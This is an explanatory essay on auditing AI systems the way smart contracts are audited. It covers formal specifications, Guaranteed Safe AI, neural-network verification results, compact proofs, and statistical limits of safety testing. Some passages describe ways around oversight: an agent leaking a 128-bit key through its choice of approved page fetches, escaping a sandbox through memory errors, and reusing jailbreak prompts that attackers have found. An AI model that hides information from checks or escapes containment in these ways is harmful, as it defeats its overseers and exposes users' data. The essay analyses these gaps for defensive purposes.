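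A formal version of "does not help with a biological weapon" would have to define "help." Ammann's general form for such requirements is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Suppose a novice's chance of success is 1 in 1,000 without the chatbot and 1 in 900 with it. A verifier would need both numbers, and someone would have to decide whether the difference is acceptable. The numbers depend on the user's skill, equipment and other sources of information, none of which is available to the model. An explanation that helps the novice may also help someone else design a vaccine.

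A narrower rule is much easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that provably cannot synthesise certain pathogens, and a machine could enforce that rule by comparing each order with a list. They also describe a more ambitious system that would verify, for any genetic sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. This system would need a model of how molecular structure causes disease, because a list cannot include a pathogen nobody has described.

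Deceiving someone usually means trying to make them believe something one believes to be false, so a specification for "does not deceive the user" would have to cover the model's beliefs, the user's beliefs and the effect of the answer. Checking for false statements would not be enough. If a buyer asks whether a flat has damp and the estate agent's chatbot replies that the walls were painted last month, the reply may be true and still mislead. An honest mistake is false without being deceptive. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that an AI system should never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, and conclude that verifying it would require a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody can interpret the network. They expect similar difficulty with a rule against lying.

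Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless want developers to run only systems that provably never lie and never invent biological weapons. They suggest starting with easier requirements, such as making it impossible to enter a computer without valid credentials.

Contract designers also struggle to find the right invariants, as the Balancer theft showed. But once they know what they want, they can usually write it in terms of quantities the program already stores, such as debts and balances. A network has no number that stands for "harm" or "deceive" the way `debt` stands for all the DAI in existence.

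### Behaviour documents as specifications in prose

Developers do publish statements of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec contains a fairly small set of hard rules, which users and business customers cannot override, and a larger set of defaults, which they can. The hard rules take priority if someone asks for help making a bomb, but if someone asks the model to mock them, it should generally do so despite a default against abuse.

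The Model Spec also gives examples of answers that comply and answers that don't. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should provide it. Making the user justify the business ethically first would break the rule on assuming good intentions. OpenAI describes "be honest" as a good value but "not a complete decision procedure", so the Model Spec also covers a conflict between honesty and warmth. The model should be polite but should not tell white lies that amount to flattery against the user's interests.

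An auditor can check a good deal against such a document. OpenAI's standard for a rule is that one reader should be able to write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking it. An auditor could give the same answers to several reviewers and measure how often they agree. If they often disagree, the rule is too vague to test. Checking other commitments requires access to the company. For example, OpenAI undertakes to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue, which an auditor would have to check against training records. The document also describes only the model, not the whole product, so it leaves out much of what a filter or a monitoring system should do.

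A model's departure from its specification isn't always a defect, because the specification may describe behaviour planned for later. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, which added rules for agents that act in the world, for teenage users and for people who show signs of delusion or mania. An auditor would therefore have to name the version used, as smart-contract auditors name a commit.

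*SpecEval* (2025) measured how well 16 models from six developers followed their developers' written rules. A program turned each rule into test prompts, 2,360 in all, and language models judged the answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 per cent on Claude's constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation and on regulated advice. OpenAI's models tended to do better at avoiding judgemental refusals.

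A single counterexample refutes an invariant, so a system that scored 84 per cent would fail a proof. But the researchers wrote the prompts to test particular rules, so the score doesn't estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. It also depends on how the judging models interpret the prose, so judging errors could account for some of the missing 16 points. Both companies have since released newer models.

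*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test suite for measuring how well models follow the Model Spec. The suite covers as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time, and attributes a small part of it to judging older models by newer rules. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should report how closely their models follow these documents and how they ensure it. Such reports would make the documents more useful to an auditor, but the wording of each rule would still be open to interpretation.

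### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want something much closer to contract verification. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what its builders are unsure about.
- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a proof, or a reliable limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

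In the DNA example, the world model would describe how sequences relate to disease, and the specification would set the highest acceptable risk. When the AI system proposed a sequence, the verifier would have to show that the sequence's risk was within that limit before the machine could make it. The verifier can check each proposal separately, so nobody has to understand the network that produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler backup system if observations contradict the world model.

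Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. Level 2 is prose interpreted by an AI system, which is how *SpecEval* used the companies' documents. Level 3 is handwritten formal rules for a few manageable properties, and most contract invariants would also belong there. They rank verifiers separately, from 0 to 10. Automated red-teaming reaches level 4, and they want at least level 8, where the verifier can report how much of the system's state space it has not yet covered.

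### Objections and replies

Critics object that a proof concerns symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to check a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. They showed that its design was free of certain errors, but did not prove that the rover would land safely. A proof about how an AI system affects people would need a model of those people, and biologists are far from having one. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of about two billion atoms, a notable achievement at the time. Predicting what a new virus would do to a human body is much harder. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker compares one such proposal to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

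Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. For human behaviour, it can list a range of possible actions and require the system to be safe for all of them. They also give a simple formula. If a system is provably safe according to a world model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, it should remain safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least:

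(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

With ε at 0.001, the guarantee is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. These figures are minimums, so the real chance may be much higher. Still, allowing for error can make a guarantee too weak to be useful, particularly for an agent that works for days. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a related limit and suggest approving systems for short periods.

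Another reply is that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must have a good model of the world, so the most worrying systems are also evidence that such models are possible. That may be true, but an auditor needs a model that people can inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and readability may conflict, especially in models of human behaviour. They reply more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model these are at least written down where others can challenge them. Kelp DAO's bridge, for example, relied on the assumption that one verifier would approve only valid messages, and nobody had to defend that assumption before the theft.

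Supporters of formal verification point out that they don't need to verify every possible program, because they can design new ones with proof in mind. This works well for protecting a program against attack, but it helps less in showing that the program won't harm other systems. To prove that an AI agent will never trigger an unknown flaw in another company's server, the verifier would need a description of that server and of every other system the agent might reach.

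Some critics expect that AI won't be able to help build the necessary models until it is already dangerous. AI has since become very good at writing proofs, but its proofs about open-source libraries didn't require a model of people or disease. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. One of its reasons is that developers who built only verified tools could not compete with developers of general-purpose AI.

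Users of a hosted model also cannot check for themselves that a proof describes the system in use. Ammann treats this as an open problem and suggests that cryptographic methods might let outsiders check a proof without seeing confidential details.

### ARIA's programme after its change of direction

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple started it, and Ammann now directs it. The original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could be useful in areas such as energy and medicine while working under mathematical guarantees. Ammann says one aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

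ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the agency cancelled the part on developing specialised AI because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire many of the same abilities. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof. The agency later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its applied work towards cybersecurity. It had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes that hypothesis as falsified. The revised plan of May 2026 adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

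These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the politics of AI, so the change doesn't show that the original method failed. Because of the change, the programme's main demonstrations will be about software and hardware, where engineers already know how to write many of the specifications. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from the containment of AI agents to code used on millions of Android devices. Ammann's longer list of possible applications includes medical-device controllers and smart-contract invariants.

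The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann expects that as AI agents do more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme is therefore developing ways for people to examine both, for instance by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification.

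## What can be proved about neural networks and the code around them

Some properties of a neural network can be stated exactly, such as that the label it gives an image stays the same when the image changes slightly. Software can prove such properties for small networks and, in favourable cases, for fairly large ones, but nothing proved so far comes close to covering the behaviour of a chatbot. Some of the ordinary code around a model, however, such as a program that decides which files an AI agent may open, is similar to a smart contract, and engineers can verify it in much the same way.

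### Bounding a network's output

A test runs a network on one input, while a verifier computes limits on the output for a whole set of inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual definition of the verifier's task, which is to show that no input in a chosen set produces any of a set of unsafe outputs. For the image-label property, the unsafe outputs are those in which a wrong label scores highest.

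This invented network has two inputs and two hidden units:

y = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) − ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)

The function σ, usually called ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose x<sub>1</sub> ranges from 1 to 2, x<sub>2</sub> ranges from 0 to 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y is never negative.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. The sum x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> lies between 1 and 3, and the difference x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> lies between 0 and 2. Neither can be negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. This bounds y between 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3, which doesn't prove the property.

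In fact y can never be −1, because x<sub>1</sub> would have to be 1 in the first unit and 2 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats the x<sub>1</sub> in each unit as a separate variable. Keeping the symbols avoids the mistake. ReLU changes nothing here, so y = (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) − (x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) = 2x<sub>2</sub>, which lies between 0 and 2, and this completes the proof.

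Practical tools need a version of this that works through many layers. A common choice is the zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a centre plus a set of directions in which a point can move. In the example, x<sub>1</sub> becomes 1.5 + 0.5e<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> becomes 0.5 + 0.5e<sub>2</sub>, where e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub> are unknowns between −1 and 1. The two units equal 2 + 0.5e<sub>1</sub> + 0.5e<sub>2</sub> and 1 + 0.5e<sub>1</sub> − 0.5e<sub>2</sub>. Subtracting the second from the first cancels e<sub>1</sub> and leaves 1 + e<sub>2</sub>, which again lies between 0 and 2.

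### Case splits and the worst case

The example was easy because both units were always on: their inputs were never negative. If x<sub>1</sub> can range from 0 to 2 instead, x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> lies between −1 and 2, and the second unit may be on or off. Interval arithmetic then gives a lower bound of −2 for y.

A better method draws a straight line above the bent ReLU function and uses the line as an upper limit. Between −1 and 2, that line is ⅔(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> + 1). Subtracting it from the first unit gives a lowest y of −⅔, which is closer to the truth but still not a proof. The verifier can finish by considering two cases:

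- If x<sub>1</sub> is at least x<sub>2</sub>, the second unit is on and y = 2x<sub>2</sub>.
- If x<sub>1</sub> is less than x<sub>2</sub>, the second unit is off and y = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>.

Neither expression can be negative, so the property holds.

Two uncertain units allow up to four cases, and *n* units allow up to 2<sup>n</sup>, which is about a million for 20 units and about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for 300. Good verifiers avoid most of this work by using branch and bound, which splits one unit at a time, recomputes the bounds and drops any case that the new bounds already prove. How well this works depends on the network and the property, and no method is known to be fast for all of them.

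In 2017, Katz and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this difficulty by showing that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But a verification method that was fast for all networks would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, because each of those problems can be translated into a question about a network.

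3-SAT, a standard problem of this kind, shows how such a translation works. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, that condition fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. A network can have one such unit for each condition and add up the failures. With extra units to rule out inputs between 0 and 1, the total can be zero exactly when the conditions have a solution.

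NP-completeness does not prove that verification must take exponential time. Whether every NP-complete problem has a fast method is the question of P versus NP, which is still open. Many researchers used to rely on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed for 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2<sup>cn</sup> for *n* variables and some fixed positive *c*. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the exponent in the new algorithm's running time is proportional to

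n × log log n ÷ √(log n)

which eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*.

Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that it will never beat the method used in practical 3-SAT solvers, which learns a new rule from each dead end. The practical limits on verifying a network are the same as before. But a report that calls complete verification impossible because it must take exponential time now relies on a hypothesis known to be false.

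### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared network verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The verifier can prove the property, produce a counterexample or stop without an answer. It earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 points for an incorrect one.

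The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94 per cent. It combines straight-line bounds of the kind shown above with branch and bound, and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. It proved the property in 1,982 of the solved tasks and found a counterexample, which shows that the network violates the property, in the other 1,182. No tool proved any property for a set of networks that recognise traffic signs, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 tasks.

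The overall percentage also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Participants voted on what to include, and almost a third of the tasks concern two sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants) each. Without those, the winner's share is 91 per cent. The results for particular groups of networks vary much more:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved by the winner |
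|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | Stability over a range of starting states | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules about which turn to advise | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | Same label under small pixel changes | 177 of 200 |
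| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change | 18 of 18 |

Verification tools have improved a lot since researchers first tried to verify the properties of the aircraft networks, when some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within a limit of about two minutes per property.

Difficulty depends on more than size. The winner solved every task for VGG-16 but only 62 per cent of those for vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply computed quantities together and use exponentials, and both operations are harder to bound than ReLU. The designers also made the vision transformer tasks harder by removing any image that a simple verifier could handle. But they had made the networks shallower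 and narrower than usual to give verification a chance of succeeding, and the networks label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but they lose some accuracy. Another of the competition's benchmarks uses networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One network labels 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66.0 per cent would keep a correct label when each pixel could change by 2/255 of its range. In a network built to withstand changes of 8/255, those figures fall to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Even with 1,000 seconds for each image, about 5 per cent of the verification attempts across six such networks ran out of time.

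Verifiers are software too, and some gave wrong answers. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, received 94 penalties for incorrect answers or counterexamples that failed a check. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, far more than the winner. But the benchmark's designers had already removed most images with a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would also have scored full marks. ACT may have found a better method or made mistakes that this benchmark can't reveal.

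Rounding also causes trouble when an input lies very close to the boundary between two labels, because a small numerical difference can change the answer. The organisers now test each counterexample on a fixed version of standard software. They eventually want tools to output a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean does for mathematics. An auditor who relied on today's tools would have to trust most of their code.

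### From small networks to language models

GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight language model, has roughly 120 billion parameters, about 870 times as many as VGG-16 and more than 1.5 million times as many as the vision transformers. The competition's tools would have to improve enormously to verify even simple properties of such a model.

Text also makes the set of inputs hard to describe. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10<sup>94</sup> possible prompts of 20 fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try every one. Practical verification therefore needs inputs with a structure the verifier can exploit, such as sentences that follow a fixed grammar. A general chatbot's inputs lack such a structure, but a banking assistant's might have one if it accepts only "pay [amount]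 to [account]".

The sentence classifiers in the competition show one way round this. Their designers took two sets of sentences, one in which someone asks whether they are talking to a machine and another containing medical questions. They generated rewordings of each sentence and used a separate language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. The smallest box around those lists became the input set, and the verifier had to prove that a small classifier labelled everything inside it correctly.

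The designers suggest that verified classifiers like these could screen requests before a larger model receives them. But the proof starts from the numbers that the separate language model produces, so it does not cover that model's mistakes. A new rewording can fall outside the box, and a point inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The winning tool found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but the results are hard to interpret because some of those counterexamples may be inputs that no user could type.

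Researchers have also obtained guarantees for internal steps of larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds to attention in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. Attention is the step that determines how much weight each earlier piece of text receives. The bounds cover small neighbourhoods around a handful of inputs in the first two layers and do not yet extend to the text GPT-2 generates.

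Proofs about a physical task can reach further if the surroundings are simple enough. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, set out to find every starting position from which a robot would never hit an obstacle. The robot measures distances with a laser scanner, and a ReLU network turns those measurements into movements. Their method has three stages:

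1. Divide the floor plan into regions where the laser measurements change in a straight line with the robot's position.
2. For each region, work out which other regions the robot could enter next. One solver proposes combinations of units that are on or off, and another rejects those that the weights and the robot's movement make impossible.
3. Mark the obstacles as unsafe and work backwards, removing every region that could lead to one.

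The remaining regions are safe starting positions. This is a property people care about, unlike the behaviour of pixels, but the result depends on a flat floor, known obstacles with straight edges, a scanner that always faces the same way and a simple equation for the robot's motion.

### Compact proofs

The competition's proofs mostly cover small neighbourhoods of particular inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove claims about a network's performance over all its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what procedure a trained network has learned, and the researchers reasoned that understanding that procedure should make a shorter proof possible.

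Their networks were one-layer transformers that receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. The researchers trained 151 of them, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. They examined the weights and found that the networks give more attention to larger numbers and then copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.44, so a 50 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as a 40. The hard inputs are those like 49, 49, 49, 50, where the 50 gets only 53 per cent of the attention (3.44 ÷ (3.44 + 3)).

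There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. Trying them all gives a perfect bound but takes a lot of computation. The shorter proofs use the explanation to avoid most of that computation. One checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and shows that these are enough to give a worst case for the others.

| Proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
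|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation and fewer checks | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with simplified versions of two components | 2 million | 61.0% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. After that the bounds get much weaker, although the networks are just as accurate, because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights. Suppose ten leftover parts can each change a score by at most 0.1. Their effects may mostly cancel out, but a proof that doesn't account for how they combine must allow for a change of 1.0 in the wrong direction. If the right answer leads by only 0.8, the proof fails. One crude way of bounding the leftovers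 reduced the proved accuracy to 0.0003 per cent. Gross and colleagues see this accumulation of unexplained errors as a central obstacle to proofs about larger models.

An average is also a weak guarantee against an attacker. A proved accuracy of 95.3 per cent leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong, and an attacker can choose among them. This weakness is acceptable when the proof is used to measure how well researchers understand a network, the use that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) emphasises. It treats a compact proof as a test of an explanation. If the explanation is accurate and simple, the proof should be short and the bound tight. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have since worked on the method, but no comparable proof exists for a modern chatbot.

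### The software around the model

An AI agent can only act through other software. To send a message, for example, the model outputs a request, and an ordinary program either carries it out or rejects it. A verifier can assume that the model may request anything at any time, just as smart-contract verifiers do with outside callers. A proof about the program then doesn't depend on the model's weights, and it holds even if a user has persuaded the model to ignore its instructions.

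Consider an invented gateway between an agent and its tools. The company wants to ensure that private customer data never appears on its public website. The gateway keeps a marker, which is off when a session starts, and offers two functions:

- `read_private` turns the marker on and then gives the agent the data.
- `post_public` publishes the agent's text, but only if the marker is off.

Only the end of the session turns the marker off, and it also erases everything the agent has received. The invariant is that while the marker is off, the agent has received no private data. This holds at the start, when the agent has received nothing, and neither function can break it. Every public post therefore comes from an agent that has received no private data.

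Suppose a programmer adds `read_notes`, which opens a folder shared between sessions. An earlier session may have saved customer data there, so the agent could read it while the marker is still off. The inductive step fails for this function, and the verifier reports it. The programmer can fix this by making `read_notes` turn the marker on as well. Someone testing the gateway might have missed the leak, because it involves two sessions that each follow the rules.

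The corrected gateway still has a gap if the agent may fetch any of eight approved web pages after reading private data. Each choice of page conveys three bits of information to anyone who can see the requests, so an agent could reveal a 128-bit secret key in 43 fetches without posting anything. The proof remains valid because the property covers only posts. The company could forbid all outside requests once the marker is on, but this would make the agent less useful.

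Other parts of the surrounding software have similar limits:

| What engineers prove | Harm this excludes | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Payments above a limit need a person's approval | The agent makes a large payment alone | It buys the wrong thing, or the person approves carelessly |
| The agent's programs can't open a network connection | They attack other computers directly | A person copies a harmful program out and runs it |
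| Every answer passes through the filter | A software error lets an answer skip the filter | The filter misjudges the answer |
| Copying the weights needs two employees' keys | One dishonest employee takes them | Attackers deceive two employees, as they deceived Drift's signers |

These proofs restrict what an agent can do to other systems. They are much less useful against harmful text, because a chatbot has to send text to its user to work.

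These proofs also rest on assumptions about hardware and settings. A proof that a sandbox (a closed environment for running programs) blocks network access does not apply if an administrator starts the agent outside it. The losses from Kelp DAO's bridge came from such a setting. A useful proof would therefore have to include the settings the company actually uses, and someone would need to confirm them after every change.

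For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank areas of AI security by importance. Permissions for agents came third. Formal verification of security properties, such as proving that data can't be copied out of a system without authorisation, came ninth. Some contributors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services. The ranking shows that respondents want such proofs, but it isn't evidence that anyone has built them for a leading AI product.

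### What AI has done to the cost

Until recently, the main argument against proving software correct was the time experts needed to write the proofs. AI has weakened that argument, as the Miden review and Claude's proofs about open-source libraries show. The library proofs matter for isolating agents because a memory error in the program that reads a model's output might let a carefully built output take control of that program and escape the sandbox. A proof that the program has no memory errors would rule out this kind of escape.

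Progress in formal proof is fast enough that an account of its limits can be out of date before it is published. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow tried to explain why some results in complexity theory lacked Lean proofs. Claude had little trouble with the probability argument in one classic proof, but found it hard to prove that a simple combination of operations runs quickly on an idealised computer, a step so obvious that Fortnow had never written it down. Before the post appeared, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result Fortnow had given as an example of the difficulty, and Fortnow added that readers should perhaps ignore the whole post.

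Cheaper models have done less well at a task closer to everyday programming. *ConVer* (2026) had language models write "contracts" for functions in ordinary programs. Each contract states what a function may assume and what it must deliver, so that a verifier can check functions separately. These contracts are unrelated to the smart contracts on blockchains. The best model succeeded on seven of eleven programs with loops or recursion. Most of the failures involved complicated relationships between several functions, which a gateway with many tools would also have. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the result probably understates what is now possible.

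AI has also made network verifiers easier to build. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was written in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than the winner, and received no penalties, but it solved only 111 of the 200 vision-transformer tasks. Although the tool took little human effort to write, it still had to bound the same difficult functions and search the same cases as other verifiers. AI may find better algorithms for this, or produce the detailed explanations that compact proofs need. So far, it has reduced the work of proving things about ordinary code far more than about large networks.

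A company could therefore reverify its agent's gateway whenever a programmer adds a tool. Its engineers would still have to notice that fetching a web page can reveal a secret, and decide how much of the agent's usefulness to give up to prevent that.

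## Repeatable failures in contracts and sampled behaviour in models

Proofs cover very little of what a chatbot does, so assessors have to judge most of its behaviour from tests. The case for auditing AI systems like contracts depends on these tests predicting behaviour in use. Testing a contract settles what it will do in the case tested, but testing a model gives only an estimate, which may not hold for people who write different prompts.

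### Replaying a transaction

The ethereum.org guide *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM)* describes Ethereum's rules as a mathematical function:

Y(S, T) = S′

Here S is the current state, including every balance and every contract's stored data, T is a set of new transactions, and S′ is the resulting state. The same S and T always give the same S′, so a transaction that empties a pool once will do so every time anyone runs it from the same state. One working exploit therefore proves that a flaw exists.

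Nobody has to attack the live pool to find out. Fork testing runs transactions on a private copy of the live blockchain. With the tools in Foundry's *Fork Testing*, the documentation of a toolkit for contract programmers, a tester could check a suspected flaw like this:

1. Copy the state at a chosen block (a numbered batch of transactions). Fixing the block number keeps the test repeatable while the live chain moves on.
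2. Set up the attack. The toolkit can give an account any number of tokens, send calls from any address without its key and move the clock forward.
3. Run the attack and compare the balances before and after.
4. Replace the pool's code with the repaired version and run the same attack again.

Replaying a past theft takes more care, because earlier transactions in the same block may have changed the chain's state. Bobadilla and colleagues copied the chain as it stood one block earlier and re-ran the transactions that came before each attack. Their added checks stopped all 28 attacks they replayed. For ordinary past transactions, they also ran an unrepaired copy of the contract as a control. The control failed to reproduce the original record in 296 of 108,637 cases, because of differences in the replay rather than random behaviour in the contracts. In 185 cases, the replay had allowed more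 gas than the original transaction, so a call that had originally run out of gas succeeded. In the other 111, small differences in earlier transactions had added up.

Predicting the state in which a transaction will run is harder. In *TxT*, Ivanov, Yan and Kompalli (2023) describe a contract that works on a test network and fails on the live one. The address it pays belongs to an ordinary account on the test network, but on the live network it belongs to a contract that rejects payments. Five analysis tools missed the problem. Ivanov and colleagues built a tool that previews a transaction on an up-to-date copy of the live chain and warns the user if anything the result depends on has changed since. By their count, it could verify 96.5 per cent of 1.3 billion past Ethereum transactions. The exceptions use values that earlier transactions do not determine, such as a number set when the block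 is produced.

Because a contract repeats its behaviour exactly, a flaw found in testing will also be there in use. But passing tests don't rule out flaws that only untried inputs would trigger. Balancer's pools processed ordinary trades for years before an attacker sent the sequence that drained them.

### What ten thousand clean trials show

Language models usually generate each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce ten refusals and then a harmful answer. A tester who controlled the weights, the software and the random numbers could in principle repeat that answer exactly, but users need to know how often such answers occur.

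Suppose each trial has the same chance *p* of failing, and the trials are independent. The chance that all *n* trials succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If testers see no failures, they can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run became very unlikely. Taking "very unlikely" to mean a chance of 5 per cent, the upper limit is the value of *p* for which

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

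p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, the failure rate after 10,000 clean trials could still be 3 in 10,000, or 0.03 per cent. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, but testers would need 300 million clean trials to bring the upper limit down to one expected failure in 100 million uses.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to compare models, and shows that the result depends on whether "failure" means only harmful answers or also includes other non-refusals and gibberish. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to avoid running so many trials by replacing the count of failures with a continuous measure of risk and projecting how that measure grows from a small test to large-scale use.

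The trials also have to be independent. If testers run 100 prompts 100 times each, they learn a lot about those 100 prompts. But when they estimate what share of other prompts would make the model fail, *n* is only 100, so the upper limit is 3 per cent.

Developers often don't publish enough detail to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results in developers' reports. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task. An Anthropic result was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times, and a report on Google's Gemini allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the task's complexity. None of these counts can simply be used as *n*. A reported 0 per cent may also have been rounded down from a figure such as 0.4 per cent, which would mean 40 failures in 10,000 trials. The study deliberately looked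 for zeros, so it does not show how common such reporting is.

Some models have very clean records on narrow tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on questions generated from templates, and nine combinations of model and template produced no failures in 100,000 trials. "Five nines" means 99.999 per cent reliability, or one failure in 100,000. By the rule of three, a model with this record could still have a true failure rate of three in 100,000.

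### Inputs chosen by an attacker

The rule of three is valid only if the test prompts are random draws from the prompts people will send after deployment. An attacker instead searches for a prompt that works and then sends only that one.

Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model explain how to produce a poison. A test of 10,000 random prompts would miss the failure 99 per cent of the time. But someone who finds such a prompt can reuse it and post it online, and it may work nearly every time for anyone who copies it. More random trials would improve the estimated failure rate for ordinary users but provide almost no information about attackers. The useful measurement for attackers is how much skill and time they need to find a prompt that works.

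Failures often cluster, which makes it easier for an attacker who has found one to find more. In one set of questions in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a small mathematics model's failures were concentrated on certain values of one parameter. An even spread would have required 82 to 90 per cent of them to fall on other values.

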